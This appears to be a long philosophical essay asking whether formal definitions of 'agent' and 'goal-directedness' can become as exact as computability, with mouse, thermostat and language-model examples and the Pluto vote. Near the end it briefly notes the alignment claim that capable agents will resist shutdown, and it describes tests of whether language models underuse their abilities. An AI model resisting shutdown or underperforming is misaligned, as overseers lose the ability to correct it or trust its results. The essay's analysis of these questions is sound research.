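Gödel had good reason to be cautious, because agreement between definitions is weak evidence unless people arrived at them independently. Church and his students Kleene and J. B. Rosser worked on the Princeton definitions, and Gödel presented his version in lectures there in 1934. If they had all overlooked the same kind of calculation, their definitions could still have agreed. Turing was in Cambridge and knew little of this work. Kennedy quotes the logician Robin Gandy, who thought this isolation was almost the reason Turing succeeded.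 Emil Post's definition, also from 1936, drew on his own research from the 1920s. These separate origins make a shared oversight less likely, although everyone involved knew about Hilbert's program and its questions about mechanical methods.

Even independent definitions can converge on the wrong concept. The primitive recursive functions have several equivalent definitions, but the class leaves out some functions that anyone can compute in principle, such as the Ackermann function. So when several definitions pick out the same class, this suggests that the class is mathematically important, but we need another reason to identify it with the informal concept. Turing's analysis supplied that reason for computability.

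Where the definitions agree also matters. Anyone would have discarded a definition of dimension that gave the wrong answer for a plane, so agreement about planes is weak evidence that there was something definite to find. The inductive and covering definitions also agree on every irregular subset of ordinary space, which is much better evidence because their inventors could not have checked all of these in advance.

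### Gödel's remark about formalism

In a lecture at Princeton in 1946, Gödel said that computability was the first interesting epistemological notion to have an "absolute" definition, by which he meant one that does not depend on the choice of formalism. He contrasted it with two notions that seemed to lack one:

- Provability: someone who accepts the axioms of a formal system for arithmetic has just as good a reason to accept that the system is consistent. But by a theorem of Gödel's from 1931, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the missing statement as an axiom produces a stronger system with the same limitation, so no such system includes everything that we could justifiably prove.
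- Definability: the ordinals continue the sequence 0, 1, 2, … past infinity, and there are more of them than there are descriptions in any ordinary language. So there must be a least ordinal that the language cannot define. But we have just described it as "the least ordinal that the language cannot define", so the language does not include everything that we can define.

In both cases, reflecting on a formalism takes us outside it. This doesn't happen with computability, because the usual way of constructing a function that isn't on a list fails once the list includes partial functions. Gödel called this "a kind of miracle".

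Provability and definability also began with many agreed cases. Nobody doubts that 2 + 2 = 4 is provable, for example, and any adequate system for arithmetic proves it. But agreement on many such cases was evidently not enough to produce a definition that works for every formalism.

Gödel hoped that one might still find absolute definitions of provability and definability. Kennedy's *On Formalism Freeness* (2013) tries to do this for definability. It starts from Gödel's constructible universe, which one builds in stages by adding the sets that first-order logic can define from the previous stage. One then repeats the construction with other logics to see whether the result changes. Kennedy reports that many of them produce the same universe. Second-order logic produces a different one, which Gödel had also considered as an account of definability, and some logics may produce new ones. So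 definability does not depend on every detail of the formalism, but it isn't absolute in the way that computability is.

### Computability still depends on notation

Even for computability, Gödel's claim needs a qualification. In *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, Rescorla considers a machine that doubles the number of strokes on its tape. If n strokes stand for the number n, the machine computes 2n. Some textbooks use n + 1 strokes for n, so that zero also has a mark, and the same machine then computes 2n + 1. Others use n + 1 strokes for inputs but n strokes for outputs, which gives 2n + 2. The set of functions that machines can compute is the same under all three conventions.

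Less ordinary notations, like the one that marks certain numerals with a star, do change which sets a machine can identify. Rescorla's own example uses only strokes. Strings with an even number of strokes stand, in increasing order, for the members of a set X that no machine can identify in the usual notation, and strings with an odd number stand for all other numbers. To identify members of X in this new notation, a machine only has to check whether the number of strokes is even.

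Shapiro proved that the only functions computable in every notation are those that differ from a constant function or from f(n) = n for at most finitely many inputs. We therefore cannot solve this problem by requiring a function to be computable in every notation, since that would exclude even adding one. We have to say which notations are acceptable. Shapiro proposes accepting a notation only if there is a mechanical way to turn the numeral for any number n into the numeral for n + 1. We can then find out what a numeral stands for by starting at the numeral for zero and counting up until we reach it. If every number has exactly one numeral, this condition gives the usual computable functions.

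Rescorla objects that Shapiro's condition fails for some notations in which a number can have several numerals, and that even where it works, it doesn't capture why a notation is acceptable. In his view, a notation is acceptable because people can work out by rule which number each numeral stands for, which brings back the circularity he finds in Turing's analysis. But he accepts Church's thesis, and agrees that Shapiro's condition selects the right notations when each number has one numeral. He and Shapiro disagree about what "computable" means, but agree on which functions are computable. The dependence on notation would be more troubling if different ordinary notations made different functions computable, as different reasonable frames may make different things count as agents.

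### Keeping only the relations

We can make some concepts exact without agreeing on which things fall under them. In 1951 the philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed that exact concepts may apply to entirely different things from the old ones, as long as the relations among the new concepts correspond to the relations among the old. For example, there are two ways to identify the number two with a set, both of which begin with the empty set as zero. In one, each later number is the set whose only member is the number before it, so two is {{∅}}. In the other, each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so two is {∅, {∅}}. Two is a different set in each construction, but in both of them one comes after zero, two comes after one, and 2 + 3 = 5.

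Carnap accepted that Goodman's criterion is appropriate in some situations. Brun doubts that it fits Carnap's method, because Goodman applied it to whole systems of concepts, while Carnap described how to replace one concept at a time.

The criterion is too weak for choosing a notation. If we order the numerals in Rescorla's strange notation by the numbers they stand for, there is still one numeral for zero and a next numeral after each one. Judged only by these relations, the notation is as good as tally marks, even though Rescorla's lets a machine decide membership in X. We would need to add Shapiro's condition that people can find the next numeral by rule.

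Goodman's criterion works for numbers because arithmetic uses only the relations between them. It would not be enough for "polyhedron" or "computable", which people use to classify particular solids and functions. People use "agent" this way too, since those who ask whether a robot is an agent want an answer about that robot.

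## Whether formal definitions of agent and goal pick out the same systems

Several researchers have proposed formal definitions of "agent" that do classify particular animals and machines. Three of these, from 2018, 2022 and 2024, build on Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as acting rationally on beliefs and desires. If all three classified the same things as agents, that would be some evidence that the concept applies to a definite set of things.

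### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of hypothesis about a system. According to a device hypothesis, the system follows a rule that gives an action for each input. According to an agent hypothesis, it pursues a goal, though it may sometimes make mistakes. An observer records the system's inputs and actions (its trajectory) and calculates:

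P(agent | trajectory) = A / (A + B)

A is the average probability of the observed actions under the agent hypotheses, weighted by how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. B is the same average for the device hypotheses. The formula assumes the system was equally likely to be an agent or a device before the observer saw it act.

Orseau and colleagues compared agent and device hypotheses about a triangle moving around a simulated maze with four colored balloons. Under each agent hypothesis, the triangle's goal was to reach one of the balloons. Under the device hypotheses, each move depended only on the previous move and on what was directly in front of the triangle. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable under the agent hypotheses as under the device hypotheses. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its moves were more than 200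 million times as probable under the device hypotheses. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent because that balloon was hard to reach.

On another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned around and went to a different one. If the agent hypotheses allowed for a change of goal, the triangle was almost certainly an agent. If they didn't, its moves were more probable under the device hypotheses. Whether the triangle counts as an agent therefore depends on which hypotheses the observer considers.

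One might try to avoid this by considering every device that a computer program can describe, and giving longer programs a lower prior probability, but then the evidence for agency can never exceed a fixed limit, however long the observer watches. This is because some of these programs contain a general planner together with a goal, so a device hypothesis can imitate any agent by adding a fixed amount to the program's length. Orseau and colleagues also consider penalizing slow programs, but the agent hypotheses are not penalized for the time it takes to plan, so everything may then look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

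### What the system would have done

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets prices to maximize profit would set different ones if it learned its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if someone widened the pipe.

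Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If an experimenter swaps the cheese probabilities, choosing right succeeds with probability 0.3 and choosing left with probability 0.7, so a mouse that learns about the change will switch to the left.

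Further experiments distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If the mouse's position stopped affecting whether it got the cheese, it would no longer adapt to changes in the ice, so its position is only a means. But it adapts to changes in where the cheese is even if nothing further depends on getting it, so getting the cheese is a goal. Kenton and colleagues proved that such experiments correctly identify the decisions and goals in a causal model, given five assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy.

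They also criticize Orseau and colleagues' 2018 definition. If a system makes only one choice between two options, no hypothesis about its goal can be much simpler than a description of what it did. The definition also depends only on what a system actually does, so the rock in the pipe might count as an agent that wants to stop the water.

### How well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to actual behavior, but they measure how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or non-agent. Two of them had also worked on the 2022 definition. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

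Pursuing U does not have to mean pursuing it perfectly. For each level of expected utility that the system could achieve, they take the policy that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as possible. Let Q be the set of all these policies, one or more for each level of competence. The score of a system with policy π is then:

G(π, U) = max E[ Σᵢ ( ln q(dᵢ | oᵢ) − ln(1/nᵢ) ) ]

Here dᵢ is the system's ith decision, oᵢ is the information it has at that point, and nᵢ is the number of options. E averages over what the system does, and the maximum is over all policies q in Q. The first logarithm is high if q gave the system's decision a high probability, and the second is the value for a random guess.

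In their simplest example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or right, and makes one move. Utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Each policy in Q moves toward the cheese with some fixed probability p, and p can be anything from 0 to 1.

- A mouse that always goes toward the cheese is best predicted by p = 1. Its score is ln 1 − ln 0.5 = 0.69, which is ln 2.
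- A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time is best predicted by p = 0.8. Its score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.
- A mouse that moves at random is best predicted by p = 0.5. Its score is ln 0.5 − ln 0.5 = 0.

A mouse that always moves right, wherever the cheese is, also scores 0. Its moves are completely predictable, but not from the goal of getting cheese. A mouse that always moves away from the cheese scores 0.69, because failing every time is as unlikely to be an accident as succeeding every time. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give this second mouse a negative score instead.

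The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options. For example, ten choices between two options allow a score of up to 6.9. A higher score may therefore mean only that a system had more opportunity to show a goal, not that it is more single-minded.

### Four systems under three definitions

The table applies the definitions to a rock, a thermostat, a mouse that always goes toward the cheese, and a language model whose training has finished. An asterisk marks a verdict stated in the definition's source. The other entries follow from applying the definition to a simple model of the system.

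| System | Agent or device? (2018) | Would it adapt? (2022) | Goal-directedness score (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Device, if it is falling* | No* | 0 if it has no alternatives; 0.69 if blocking a pipe counts as one of two options |
| Thermostat | Borderline*; 0.77 probability of being an agent in the model below | No on its own, yes together with its designers* | 0.69 |
| Mouse | 0.77 probability of being an agent in the model below | Yes, if it can learn about the change* | 0.69* |
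| Language model | Depends on the goals and devices considered | Depends on whether the prompt is an input or part of the policy | Uninformative for the text it writes*; otherwise depends on the outcome chosen |

To apply the 2018 definition to the mouse, suppose it gets the cheese in all ten trials, five with the cheese on the left and five with it on the right. A device hypothesis needs two separate habits, one for each position of the cheese. If we start with no idea how strong a habit is, the probability of five identical responses is 1/6, so B = 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. An agent hypothesis needs only one number, for how reliably the mouse pursues cheese, and the probability of ten successes is A = 1/11. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36) = 0.77. After a single trial, A and B are both 1/2, so the probability is still 0.5, which confirms the objection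 about systems that make only one choice.

The thermostat gets the same results because it has the same model, with "the room is cold or warm" in place of "the cheese is on the left or right", and "turn the heating on or off" in place of "go left or right". Orseau and colleagues called the thermostat borderline for a different reason. The descriptions "start heating if the temperature is too low" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple, so neither has a clear advantage.

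Kenton and colleagues point out that an existing thermostat would not adapt if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent. For the same reason, they count the process of training an AI system by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, as an agent, but generally not the trained policy. Orseau and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of a similar case, the network that chooses moves in the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The network only reacts to positions, but the goal of winning describes its behavior far more briefly than a list of its connection strengths does.

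Suppose a language model controls a robot, and its instructions mention that the "left" button now moves the robot right. The model may well press a different button. Whether it has adapted in Kenton and colleagues' sense depends on whether its policy, which maps inputs to outputs, has changed. If the instructions are one of the inputs, the policy is the same and the model hasn't adapted. If they are part of the background that fixes the policy, the policy has changed and the model has adapted. The same ambiguity arises for humans, since one could describe a person as following a fixed rule that covers everything anyone might tell them. But Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because we can tell them about changes.

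The 2018 definition gives a probability, the 2022 definition a yes or no, and the 2024 definition a score. No choice of cutoffs for the probability and the score can make all three agree. In the simple model, the thermostat and the mouse get the same probability under the 2018 definition and the same score under the 2024 one, but the 2022 definition gives them different answers because the mouse can learn and the thermostat can't.

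Unlike the definitions of computability, these definitions of agency share a philosophical source and some authors, yet they disagree about one of the field's standard examples. A more hopeful view is that they are successive drafts. MacDermott and colleagues present their measure as an improvement on the 2022 definition, but they consider testing a system only in its usual environment a drawback and suggest testing it in altered environments too.

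The thermostat shows what this could achieve. Suppose someone has reversed the heater in half of all rooms, and a system can find out which ones. A system that does so and adjusts still scores 0.69, while an ordinary thermostat does the right thing only half the time and scores 0. These scores match the 2022 verdict. But if the heater is reversed in only one room in ten, the ordinary thermostat is right 90% of the time and scores 0.37. So someone has to decide how often to change the environment, and in which ways.

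### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise several objections to such measures, mostly to the 2024 one. They first argue that the definition is too permissive. If there is no cheese in the grid, every policy is equally good at getting cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it.

The formula gives every mouse in this situation a score of 0. Since all policies have the same expected utility, the only policy in Q is the completely random one, and it predicts no better than a random guess. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score any mouse could get here, so all behaviors come out as equally goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of the evidence for a goal, and a mouse that loves cheese can't provide any evidence of this in an empty grid.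 This answers the objection, which would be serious if the score measured how much a mouse wants cheese. It also means that the formula does not make the concept of having a goal exact. The 2022 definition does better in this case because it depends on what the mouse would do if there were cheese.

In another example, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse can affect the outcome depends on how we describe the outcome. If the only outcome is being swallowed, every mouse scores 0. If we also record which side the mouse fell in from, a mouse that always moves right scores 0.69 for the goal of falling in from the right, even though its behavior hasn't changed.

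MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility function over its own actions, which is a version of Shah's construction. They avoid it by allowing utility functions only over chosen variables that exclude the actions, so they don't consider it informative to score a language model on the text it writes.

### How finely to describe a goal

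Even if we agree that the mouse has a goal, it is unclear what the goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, and whether it would be satisfied with the legal right to the cheese. We can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and the observed behavior may fit both versions equally well.

An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They calculated the best policy for crossing a simulated grid to reach a goal region beside a cliff, then enlarged the region from one square to four. The policy's score for reaching the region fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a large region is easier to reach by accident. But the policy always headed for the nearest part of the region. When the researchers searched for the utility function that best predicted its behavior, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because they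 could find a function that rewarded only the nearest squares. This narrower goal explained the policy's behavior better than the goal it was calculated to achieve.

Experiments can settle some of these questions. For example, one can offer a mouse another cheese to find out whether it wants cheddar in particular. Kenton and colleagues' approach suits this well because they ask how behavior would change. But an experiment can only distinguish between descriptions someone has thought of, and there are endlessly many possible descriptions.

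One could also look for the goal inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained two kinds of classifier to tell from a network's connection strengths which task it had learned. Neither did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not store goals in a recognizable form, but concede that a different kind of classifier might have succeeded. These two failures on very simple networks are weak evidence about larger ones.

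### Two mice

In the last example, two mice smell the same cheese and move at the same time, each taking account of what the other does. The causal diagram then contains a loop, so the usual method of calculating probabilities from such diagrams no longer works. Game theory can handle some of these cases, but it requires assumptions about, for example, whether the mice are cooperating or competing, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

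Letting the mice move in turn would remove the loop. But a mouse that saw the other walk away from the cheese would still have to judge whether the other was bluffing or just had a poor sense of smell.

As with computability, the difficulty of working out particular cases does not make the concept inexact. A more serious problem is that game theory sometimes allows several stable outcomes. A hypothesis about the mice's goals then gives no unique prediction without a rule for choosing between those outcomes.

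Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the framework someone uses to model it, not a property of the system itself. But this fit can still be a matter of fact, since anyone who uses the same model of the mouse will calculate the same 0.19.

### Four choices in every frame

Abel and colleagues call these prior choices a frame, and argue that each of their four conditions for agency depends on one:

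- Boundary: if a program processes images with a neural network, we can draw the boundary of the agent around the whole network or around only its last few layers.
- Source of action: whether something causes its own actions depends on which variables we include in the causal model.
- Goal: a reward that is always zero is consistent with any behavior at all, because every action is then equally good. A preference for simple or useful explanations can exclude such a reward, but that preference is itself a choice.
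- Adaptivity: a policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts. If only changes in the rule count, the same policy is not adaptive.

They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave an exact definition of frames and a proof to later work, but the formal definitions support it. Orseau and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs. Whether a language model is an agent under the 2022 definition depends on what counts as a change of policy. MacDermott and colleagues also found that Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies an agent in one diagram of the mouse but not in another, although the two diagrams describe essentially the same situation. Only the first diagram has separate variables for the mechanisms behind the mouse's choice and its consequences.

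Kenton and colleagues give an example in which a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives a correct or incorrect reading. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is the goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out the reading, producing the right thermometer becomes the goal.

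These descriptions don't contradict each other. By choosing a blueprint, the designer also chose what kind of thermometer to make. The choice of variables is partly constrained, since Kenton and colleagues advise using only variables we know how to measure and change, but more than one set can satisfy this advice.

### The comparison with velocity

Depending on a frame does not make agency inexact. Velocity depends on a frame too. A passenger who walks forward at 1 meter per second in a train moving at 30 meters per second has a velocity of 1 meter per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. This doesn't make velocity vague, because a rule converts the first value into the second by adding the train's velocity. Near the speed of light, the rule is different but just as exact. Observers also agree about some things without any conversion, such as how fast two passengers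 are moving relative to each other.

A concept can be exact without a conversion rule, as long as the frame and the system together determine the answer in every case. The rule lets us treat 1 and 31 as two descriptions of the same motion instead of answers to unrelated questions.

Some rules of this kind exist for agency. MacDermott and colleagues proved that their score stays the same if we multiply a utility function by any number except zero or add a constant. They also proved a rule for more distant goals. If a system can affect next week's events only through tomorrow's, its score for tomorrow's events is at least as high as its score for next week's. This rule gives a lower limit for tomorrow's score, but not its exact value.

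Other rules apply when we replace a detailed model with a coarser one. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies two agents here, and they suggested that a less detailed model would contain only one. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proves a version of this suggestion. The coarser model leaves out the critic and has a single agent whose utility is the reward. Similarly, if we leave out a decision in the thermometer example, the variables it directly affects take its place.

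*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) examines what happens when we move that boundary. A program that plays video games often shrinks the screen image before processing it, and we can count this step as part of the program or part of its environment. The program behaves the same either way, but the value of a situation, meaning the most reward one can expect from it, may differ. Suppose two equally likely situations bring rewards of 1 and 0 but look the same after shrinking. They count as two situations with values 1 and 0 if shrinking is part of the program, but as one situation with value 0.5 if it is part of the environment.

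Moving the boundary also affects what one can prove. In this example there is only one possible action, so the program always earns 0.5 on average. A standard theorem guarantees 0.5 with one boundary but only −0.5 with the other. Jiang therefore proved a new guarantee using only quantities that are the same for every boundary, and it gives 0.5 in both cases. Agency researchers could similarly look for properties that do not depend on the frame.

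But these rules work in only one direction. We can't recover 1 and 0 from their average, 0.5, and we can't tell from the coarse model of the actor-critic system that it has two parts. By contrast, we can always convert a velocity back by subtracting the velocity of the train. One-way rules would be enough if everyone accepted a single most detailed model and derived the others from it, but nobody has proposed such a model for agency.

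A reversible rule exists for a much weaker concept of agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations, and defines an agent as any function that gives the probability of each action after each history of interaction. An environment is the same kind of function with actions and observations exchanged. Swapping actions and observations therefore makes the room an agent and the thermostat its environment. The definition and the rule are both exact, but the concept doesn't help us decide which things have goals, because it applies to the room as readily as to the thermostat.

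No general rule converts a system's score for one goal into its score for another, at least for the 2024 score. A mouse that moves at random and a mouse that always moves right both score 0 for getting the cheese, but for ending up on the right, the first scores 0 and the second scores 0.69. Since their cheese scores are the same, no rule could calculate their scores for ending up on the right from those alone. We have to use the record of how each mouse behaved.

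Observers who use different frames can agree on that record. They can also agree that the thermostat scores 0.69 for keeping the room near its set temperature, and that it would not adapt if someone reversed the heater. Both statements are exact, but no rule combines them into a verdict on whether the thermostat is an agent.

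## A community that needs one definition

People can prove that a method exists without defining "method", as when they demonstrate long division. But a proof that no method exists has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, so it requires a definition. Logicians needed one in the 1930s to prove that no method could solve a particular problem.

### Hilbert's decision problem

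The decision problem is to find a method that determines, for any formula of first-order logic, whether it is provable. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called this the main problem of mathematical logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they expected a solution, and they had some reason to. Hilbert and Paul Bernays already had a method for formulas built with words such as "and", "or" and "not". Leopold Löwenheim's work showed that there was also one for formulas that contain properties, such as "is even", but no relations, such as "is smaller than". Neither result required a definition of "method", because people could try the methods and see that they worked.

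In 1936 Church and Turing independently proved that no method works for the whole of first-order logic. In modern terms, Turing's argument has two steps:

1. No machine can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a machine H could. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, so H cannot exist.
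2. For every program and input, we can write a formula of logic that is provable exactly if the program stops. A machine that solved the decision problem could therefore do the work of H.

This proves only that no Turing machine solves the decision problem. To conclude that no method does, we also need Turing's claim that his machines can carry out every method a human clerk could follow. Church had presented his own version of this claim as a definition. Emil Post objected that it was a working hypothesis, and that calling it a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". A single method that no Turing machine could carry out would refute the hypothesis and reopen the problem.

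The need for a negative answer also affected which definition of "method" was suitable. An impossibility proof still holds if the definition is too broad, because a problem that no method in a broad class can solve can't be solved by any method in a narrower class within it. If the definition is too narrow, a method it leaves out might still solve the problem. So logicians could count functions as computable even when computing them would take longer than the age of the universe, and doing so made the negative answer stronger.

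This need existed before the definitions, and both Church and Turing proposed theirs while working on the decision problem. The need gave logicians a reason to care whether a definition covered everything, though it isn't the whole explanation, since mathematicians from Richard Dedekind to Gödel had been developing recursive functions for decades. Hilbert and Ackermann evidently accepted the result, because they deleted their optimistic prediction from the 1938 edition of their book.

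### The vote on "planet"

Astronomers needed a definition for a more practical reason. In the 1990s they began to find objects beyond Neptune with orbits like Pluto's, and in 2005 they found Eris, which is about as large as Pluto. Cooper (2026) writes in *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status* that either Eris was the tenth planet or it was hard to see why Pluto was the ninth.

Astronomers also had an organization that could decide on a definition of "planet", the International Astronomical Union (IAU). After two years of work, the IAU (2006) released a draft definition on August 16 that would have given the solar system 12 planets, including Pluto and the asteroid Ceres. Eight days later, its members adopted a stricter one. Pluto, Eris and Ceres don't meet it because they have not cleared the neighborhoods of their orbits. The members put them in a new category, "dwarf planets",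 which the IAU does not count as planets.

The IAU (2006) reported that the definition passed by a great majority, without a count. A separate resolution on Pluto's new status passed by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions. More than 2,500 astronomers attended the meeting, so about one in six took part in that vote.

Twenty years later, some astronomers still reject the outcome. The planetary scientist Paul Byrne told Cooper that Pluto is a planet, and so are Ceres, Eris and several similar bodies. Others have objected on patriotic grounds, because Pluto was the only planet discovered by an American. According to n-tv's *Nasa-Chef entfacht Streit um Planetenstatus von Pluto neu* (2026), this is the main reason NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, wants to restore Pluto's status as a planet.

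The 2006 definition also leaves new cases open, because it covers only our own solar system. National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) describes a gaseous world almost as large as Jupiter that orbits a brown dwarf, an object too heavy to be a planet and too light to be a star. The brown dwarf itself orbits a star. The astronomers who reported this system in 2026 weren't sure whether to call the gaseous world a planet, a moon or something else.

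The vote gave the IAU what it needed, an official list and a way to classify new objects. But an astronomer who still calls Pluto a planet doesn't make a false prediction or contradict a theorem. Church and Turing needed a definition that could support a proof, which a vote can't provide. Someone who thinks Turing's definition is too narrow has to produce a method that it leaves out.

### Who needs "agent" defined

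No organization can define "agent" with the kind of authority the IAU has in astronomy, and people want a definition for different purposes.

Alignment theorists want to make general claims about sufficiently capable agents, for example that most will resist being switched off, whatever their goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also need to know what is not an agent, because they propose building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but pursues no goals. One danger is that its predictions might influence events, as a forecast can influence an election, so they suggest asking it about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect.

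Their problem resembles the decision problem. Building an AI agent is enough to show that such agents are possible, but to show that a system is not an agent, one has to know what every agent must have. Bengio and colleagues describe agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals, which is a reasonable start but too vague for a proof. As with "method", a definition that is too broad would be safer than one that is too narrow, because treating a harmless system as an agent would waste some effort, while overlooking a dangerous agent could be disastrous.

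The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes three contexts in which biologists attribute goals. One is an old debate about why living things seem directed toward ends. Another is the psychological question of which animals are capable of goal-directed behavior. A plant growing toward the light is relevant to the first context but hardly to the second.

Some theorists of biology care most that an organism can get something wrong. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, trace the standards for getting something wrong to the way an organism maintains itself, whereas most work in their field traces them to evolutionary history. A chess program doesn't maintain itself and didn't evolve, so on both accounts it would presumably have no goals of its own, even though the people testing it may want to know how hard it tries to win.

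Lawyers mostly want to know who is responsible when something goes wrong. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 philosophical papers on the ethics of AI agents. One of these papers argues that responsibility is clear when people fully control a system and harder to assign when the system is unpredictable. Another points out that a system can operate without human help and still only give advice, leaving the decision to a person. These distinctions matter for liability but don't depend on whether the system has goals.

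Cheong and colleagues also warn that software engineers and philosophers use "agent" differently. Engineers usually mean a program that carries out tasks on its own. Philosophers associate the word with intentional action, and many would want to know about the mental states behind the action. A company can therefore advertise a program as an agent without implying that it has intentions.

### A theorem about general agents

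Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked in *General agents contain world models* whether an AI system could become good at many long tasks without learning how its environment works. Some researchers had hoped so, because accurate models of the world are hard to learn. Building such a system would show that the answer is yes, but a negative answer has to cover every possible system, so Richens and colleagues needed a definition.

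In their setup, an environment has finitely many states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent always knows which state it is in. A goal is a list of subgoals to complete in order, or a choice between several such lists. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine in a series of steps, or else find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest list.

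An agent is then a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and gives an action. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible rule)

where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this robot has to succeed at least 60% of the time.

Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who knows how such an agent would act for each goal can work out the environment's probabilities. If an action really leads to some state with probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

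√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.3. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.07. The same bound holds for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 and goals of depth 901. So even an unreliable agent must reflect its environment accurately if it can pursue long enough goals.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time. We tell a robot that it will pull the lever 100 times, and that it must first press one of two buttons. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and if it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. When r is 10, a good robot presses blue, and when r is 50, it presses red. The best possible robot switches from blue to red at r = 30, so by varying r, we can learn that the probability is close to 0.3. A less reliable robot may switch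 a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate.

This argument does not work for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities. For instance, a robot that has to open a door on its next step only needs to know which lever is most likely to work, not how likely. The 2021 review of goal-directedness found that it was mainly alignment researchers who required agents to be far-sighted. The theorem gives them a reason for this requirement, since its conclusion is false for short-sighted agents.

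Shah's construction, which gives every system a utility function that it maximizes, isn't a problem for this definition, because the researcher supplies the goals rather than inferring them from the agent's behavior. But this also makes the definition unsuitable as a general account of agency. A mouse that only ever looks for cheese is not an agent in this sense, because nobody can give it a different goal. Richens and colleagues call their definition minimalist and say it isn't meant as a complete account of goal-directed behavior. They also point out that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the information about its environment to plan.

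Their definition may be too demanding even for its purpose. According to *World Models in Pieces*, no agent can be equally reliable at all goals in a complex environment. But their proof requires competence at only a small set of goals, and in an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their method recovered the probabilities fairly accurately from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for less general agents, using goals built from only two subgoals. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, provided the environment can be reset.

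The conclusion thus holds under several changes to the definition. This is weaker than the agreement between definitions of computability, because the definitions here cover different systems. It still suggests that the theorem depends on something more general than the details of the original setup.

### Measuring effort

People who test AI systems can often manage with much less than a definition of "agent". Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to know whether language models fully use their abilities on the tasks people give them. A model that does badly may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Their score separates these explanations:

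goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

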